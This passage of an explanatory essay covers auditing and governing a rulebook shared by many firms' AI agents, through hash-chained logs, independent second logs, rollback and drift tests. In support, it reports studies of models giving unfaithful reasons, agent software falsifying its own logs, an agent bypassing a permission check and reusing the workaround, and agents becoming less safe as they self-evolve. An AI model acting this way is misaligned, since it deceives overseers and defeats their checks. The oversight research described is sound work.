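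The panel itself has to write the veto entry. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the server that issues permissions has none for that recipient and attachment. The chat confirmation shows only that somebody clicked a button under a user's account. The panel should therefore sign a hash of the exact text it approved, so that no agent can attach an old approval to a new rule.

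### Reasons on the record

An agent's stated reason for a vote may have little to do with what caused the vote. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions too, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

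Models also exaggerate when they justify changes to their own instructions. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation) and let them rewrite it repeatedly. Each model drafted a new version, tested it in conversations, and then adopted it with a written reason, dropped it, or declared the work finished. There were 54 runs, three for each model under each of three instructions: to improve itself, to make itself happier, or to do whatever it liked.

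In one run, Grok-4 added "health literacy" to a list and called the result "a genuine step forward". GPT-4o kept the eight-section structure of one prompt, replaced words such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded", and described the result as a remarkable evolution. These reasons are not necessarily deceptive, because a model asked to justify a change will usually produce a justification. But a firm that read only the reasons would badly misjudge the changes.

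An agent that votes for its owner's benefit has more cause to give a misleading reason, and it can easily claim to be voting for fairness. The firms can test for this by copying an agent, altering the proposal so that a different firm gains, and asking the copy to vote again. If the vote flips but the stated reason is still "fairness to all firms", that reason did not determine the vote. The operator would need to repeat the test several times, since a model's vote can also change by chance.

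### A log with three entries

The record is useful only if nobody can quietly rewrite it, and hashes can provide this. Suppose an append-only log has three entries: E₁ sets the cap at 2%, E₂ raises it to 3%, and E₃ adds a penalty for exceeding it. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry includes the one before it:

h₁ = H(E₁)

h₂ = H(E₂ ‖ h₁)

h₃ = H(E₃ ‖ h₂)

H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of text. Editing E₁ to put the original cap at 5% changes h₁, and therefore h₂ and h₃. Deleting E₂ or swapping two entries also changes h₃. But someone who controls the whole log could recompute all three hashes and the new chain would look valid, so the chain protects the log only if an outsider already holds a copy of h₃.

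Checking a chain means going through every entry. A Merkle tree shortens the work by combining hashes in pairs. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, use one for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. Leaving out the prefixes they add to tell entries from pairs, the tree for three entries is:

a = H(E₁), b = H(E₂), c = H(E₃)

g = H(a ‖ b)

root = H(g ‖ c)

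To confirm that E₁ is in the log, a firm that holds the root needs only b and c. It hashes E₁ to get a, combines a with b to get g, combines g with c, and compares the result with its root. A firm can also use the tree to check that nobody has rewritten old entries. If it saved g when the log had two entries, it needs only c to check that the new root still contains both of them unchanged.

If a log is stored as a hash tree, proving that it contains a given entry takes about 20 hashes for a million entries. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design that needs 3 kilobytes of proof for 80 million events. An amendment log with a few hundred entries hardly needs a tree, since any firm can check the whole chain in an instant. The tree is worth having for the much longer log of what agents did under each rule.

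### False and missing entries

A valid chain proves that nobody has altered the entries since an outsider saved a hash. It doesn't prove that the entries were true when they were written, or that the log is complete. Dai, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Hearsay* (2026) by making the software that runs a coding agent falsify its own log during the run. In 14 runs the software left out one of the model's replies, in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written, and the hash chain verified in all 28.

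Logs also lose entries by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls at once and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, 19 of 28 unmodified runs had these gaps.

Careful reading did not reliably reveal altered logs. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs and had three people read every copy. A majority of the three flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the untouched ones. The AI reader that found the most altered logs flagged 85% of them, but it also flagged 42% of the untouched ones.

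Comparing two logs worked far better. The researchers kept a separate log, outside the agent's software, of the messages that passed between that software and the model. In a test whose rules they had fixed in advance, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. An independent log can record only what passes through the point where it is placed, and here every message to the model had to pass through that point.

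Zhao proves that a second log is necessary. If a party writes all the records about itself, it can leave out a violation, and the records then look exactly as they would if the violation had never happened. Examining those records therefore cannot justify the claim that every action complied, although one well-documented violation is enough to refute it.

For the hundred agents, the vote counter could write the amendment log while the loader stores a hash of every rulebook it loads. If the loader has used a rulebook that matches no amendment in the log, someone changed the rules outside the procedure. The loader should send its hashes directly to the ten firms, because a company that keeps both logs on its server could alter both.

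Few agent systems have even the first of these protections. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades records on a scale that starts at 0, where anyone can change them unnoticed, and rises through append-only and hash-chained records to signed ones. Only two of the approaches it surveys have any protection that would expose tampering. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but Zhao notes that it does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

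### Who keeps the log and who reads it

Whoever keeps a log can show different versions of it to different readers, each with valid hashes. Laurie and colleagues concede that their own design does not prevent this, so users have to trust each log's operator. The ten firms could prevent it with little effort if the server sent every firm the latest root each day and the firms checked that they had all received the same one.

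Bindschaedler and colleagues instead publish the roots on a public blockchain, at a cost of about $2.30 per 100,000 events. This suits organisations that have not agreed on anyone to trust. The ten firms already share a server and a rulebook, so exchanging roots should be enough. Neither method preserves the entries, and a root is of little use without the text it was made from. Each firm should keep a full copy of the amendment log, which is small.

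The log of agents' actions is harder to share because it records the firms' business. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key. In a dispute over three jobs, a firm can hand over three keys without exposing the thousands of other jobs in the log.

Somebody also has to check the record. The certificate logs are useful because website owners can watch them for certificates issued in their names without their knowledge. Each of the ten firms could likewise run a program that flags any amendment affecting its own computing. Changes that harm everybody a little might not set off any firm's program, so the firms should also take turns reading every amendment in full.

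### Undoing a rule and undoing its effects

Restoring a rule takes seconds if the old text is on record, but reversing what agents did under the new rule can be slow or impossible. Compound's repair stopped its faulty payments within nine days, but the DAO still had to rely on users to return the money.

Suppose a faulty amendment lets Firm A take an extra 10% of the shared computing budget each day for three days. Firm A can return the computing by giving up 5% of the daily budget for six days. But if Firm B missed a client's deadline on the second day, returning the computing won't undo that, and no one can recall an email that a client has already read.

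Agents may also keep acting on what they learned under a repealed rule. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that bypasses a permission check and saves the workaround as a general repair skill. The agent then uses the skill in later tasks without retrieving the episode it came from. If an amendment had briefly allowed the workaround, restoring the old rule would leave the skill in place.

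A rollback procedure therefore has to begin before the amendment takes effect:

1. The software saves a checkpoint with the rulebook, the settings, each firm's budget, and the agents' memories and skills. It puts a hash of the checkpoint in the log.
2. While the new rule is in force, the software labels every action, memory and skill with the version of the rulebook that applied.
3. For the first week, agents need a person's approval for any action under the new rule that nobody could reverse, such as deleting a client's files.
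4. If a fault appears, an authorised person suspends the rule and stops any pending actions that depend on it.
5. The software restores the old text and runs a dry run with every amendment adopted since the checkpoint, in case one of them relied on the faulty rule.
6. The firms use the labels to list what agents did under the rule. They reverse what they can and agree on compensation for the rest.
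7. The software disables memories and skills formed under the faulty rule until they pass a test.

Restoring the whole checkpoint would be simpler but would also erase every good amendment and useful lesson added since it was saved. The labels let the firms remove only what came from the faulty rule, but the labels can miss a skill that an agent later learned by imitating another agent.

The restoration should go into the log as a new entry, with the faulty amendment still above it. Deleting the amendment would break the chain and remove the record that could warn future voters against repeating the mistake.

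### Rules that change without a vote

An amendment log contains only amendments, but a rule can also change while its text stays the same. Courts have changed the US Constitution this way. Richard Albert argues in *Constitutional Amendment by Constitutional Desuetude* (2014) that a provision can also lose its binding force through disuse, when officials knowingly leave it unused for a long time and publicly repudiate it. For example, Canada's constitution still lets the federal government annul provincial laws, but no government has done so since 1943, and most Canadian politicians would regard an attempt as illegitimate.

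Albert requires repudiation as well as disuse because a rule may go unused for good reasons, as a fire regulation does when there are no fires. Agents rarely announce that they have abandoned a rule, so the firms would need a different test, such as counting how often each rule applied and how often agents followed it. These counts would distinguish a dormant rule, which never applied last year, from a rule that is still in the text but has stopped working, such as one that agents followed only three of the 40 times it applied.

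The analogy is also imperfect because officials who let a power lapse know that they have it, whereas an agent may ignore a rule it never received because its software cut off the end of a long file. In that case, the remedy is to repair the software that loads the file.

Agents can also develop shared habits that nobody proposed. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had agents play a matching game like the one Flint and colleagues used, but with ten letters to choose from. Groups of 24 agents settled on a single letter, even though the agents did not know they belonged to a group. For three of the four models, this happened within about 15 rounds.

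The researchers then limited the choice to two letters, started each group with every agent using the same one, and added agents that always chose the other. The share of these added agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the starting letter. One model's groups abandoned the less favoured letter even without these added agents. Experiments with people have put the tipping point at about 25%.

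A firm with thirty of the hundred agents cannot pass an amendment alone. But it could instruct its agents always to treat "urgent" as covering any job due that week, and other agents might adopt the habit to avoid friction. Choosing letters is a poor model for this in one respect, because the letters were interchangeable and agents gained only by matching. Here, agents that lose computing under the new reading have a reason to resist it. The risk is greatest for rules that agents interpret. Agents cannot shift the cap in Rule 12 by habit if a program measures each agent's use and cuts the agent off at 3%.

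The firms may not see such habits forming if they watch only the official channels, because agents may also influence each other through shared files or other routes not meant for messages.

### When a habit becomes a norm

Agents can behave alike without sharing a rule. They may be copying each other, or each may have worked out separately that the behaviour benefits it. *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) follows earlier research on people and treats a norm as behaviour plus two kinds of expectation: what members think others typically do, and what they think members ought to do.

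In one experiment, groups of four agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds. After every round, the researchers privately asked each agent what contribution was typical and what was proper. Agents came to agree on both, but more closely on what was typical. When an agent had given less than it thought proper, it tended to give more in the next round. After the researchers disrupted the groups, expectations recovered faster than behaviour.

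The ten firms could use the same questions to find drift. If agents agree that everyone exceeds a limit but that nobody should, better enforcement may restore the rule. If they think exceeding it is proper, the firms have an unwritten amendment and should either adopt it or explain to the agents why the old rule stands.

Questioning agents can change their behavior. In the experiment, adding the questions raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of ten, depending on the model, partly because agents saw their earlier replies when they next decided. The firms should therefore question copies of the agents and keep the replies out of the working agents' memories. Muralidharan and colleagues used small models in their main tests, so larger ones may respond differently.

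### Many small edits

Even properly recorded amendments can add up to a change that nobody chose. Suppose agents edit Rule 12 three times, and each time the ballot compares the new wording only with the previous wording. Each percentage below is the number of distinct words two versions share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either.

| Version | Text | Shared with last version | Shared with founding text |
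|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | Each agent must use at most 2% of the daily budget | – | – |
| 1 | Each agent should use at most 2% of the daily budget | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | Each agent should use about 2% of the daily budget | 75% | 62% |
| 3 | Each agent should use a fair share of the daily budget | 62% | 47% |

Three modest edits removed the cap. The first was arguably the most damaging, even though it kept the most words, because it made the limit advisory.

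*SKILL-KD* (2026) found similar patterns in the edit histories of agents that maintain a library of written skills. Agents kept revising one rule, for extracting numbers from documents, to fit the latest example. Each edit was reasonable, but the agents could not see which earlier cases the wording was meant to handle. Other skills filled up with incidental details, and some edits overwrote instructions that had been working. Showing the editing agent related past cases before each change reduced the problem, which is another reason to keep test results with each amendment.

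Values can disappear the same way. In 22 of Stroganov's 54 runs, a model's prompt lost all mention of at least one of four values: honesty, helpfulness, safety and admitting uncertainty. This count comes from a word search, so it doesn't show that the models behaved worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once cut its prompt from 269 words to eight and found no loss of ability in its own tests. No model wrote itself a harmful goal.

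The models were poor judges of whether their edits helped. For the runs in which the models were asked for improvements, Stroganov had five of the six compare answers written under their old and new prompts without knowing which was which. GPT-4o could not reliably tell the answers apart for any of 20 edits, although it had continued one run for 101 versions. GPT-5.1 preferred the old prompt's answer eight times and the new one's three times. The models wrote 631 notes about their edits and tests, but never considered in them that a difference between two versions might be due to chance.

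Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 72% of its own drafts and declared itself finished in all nine of its runs, while GPT-4o rejected 4% and did so in one. A population of agents like GPT-4o would probably keep producing amendments that change little besides the wording, and a harmful one could easily pass among them.

### Agents that change under the same rules

An agent's conduct can deteriorate while its rulebook stays the same, because the agent also learns from its work. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this misevolution in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They had a coding agent solve ordinary software problems for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the three rounds, but only 54.4% when given the saved strategies.

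A change in how agents work together had a similar effect. Optimisation software tuned a coding workflow for performance and produced a harmless-looking design that made three attempts and chose the best. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the selection step favoured more detailed answers, including harmful ones.

The decline can be gradual or sudden. Models that trained on their own output gradually became less safe. A customer service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began offering refunds too freely.

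Agents do not seem to recover from such losses on their own. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tracked agents whose memories came only from harmless tasks. Harmful requests soon succeeded more often, and no model returned to its original level of safety. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, which raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original rate. These tests measured responses to plainly harmful requests, so they do not show how quickly an agent would forget a rule such as a limit on computing.

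### Comparing with the founding text

A check against the last version would miss most of these changes. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same weakness in agents' memories, where repeated rewriting can turn a user's mild preference into a strong one. It proposes periodically comparing the current memory with an original record that nobody can edit.

The ten firms could do this by writing 100 test cases when they adopt the rulebook, each with a request and the decision they intend. In one case, an agent that has used its 2% might ask for more to finish a job by midnight. Before each vote, copies of the agents would decide all 100 cases under the proposed rules. The ballot would list each decision that differs from the one under the current rules or from the one the firms originally intended, and show which of the two it differs from.

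If each amendment changes three decisions, none looks drastic, but ten of them could change 30. The firms could require the panel to review any proposal that would bring the number of decisions that differ from the founding ones above 15, even if it changes only one. Artikis limits the size of each change but doesn't track the running total.

The firms should also run the cases every month, even if nobody has proposed a change. If the decisions have changed but the text of the rules hasn't, the cause must be something else, such as the agents' memories, their habits or a new model version. Each case needs several runs, because a model may decide the same case differently by chance. The firms should keep some cases secret so that agents can't learn to pass the test while behaving differently at work.

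A difference from the founding text warrants a review, but it doesn't prove that something has gone wrong. The founders guessed at the 2% cap, and experience may justify 3%. If the firms prefer the new decisions, they can approve them and record why. They should still keep the original cases as the baseline, because replacing them after every review would let the rules drift just as far through a series of approved changes.
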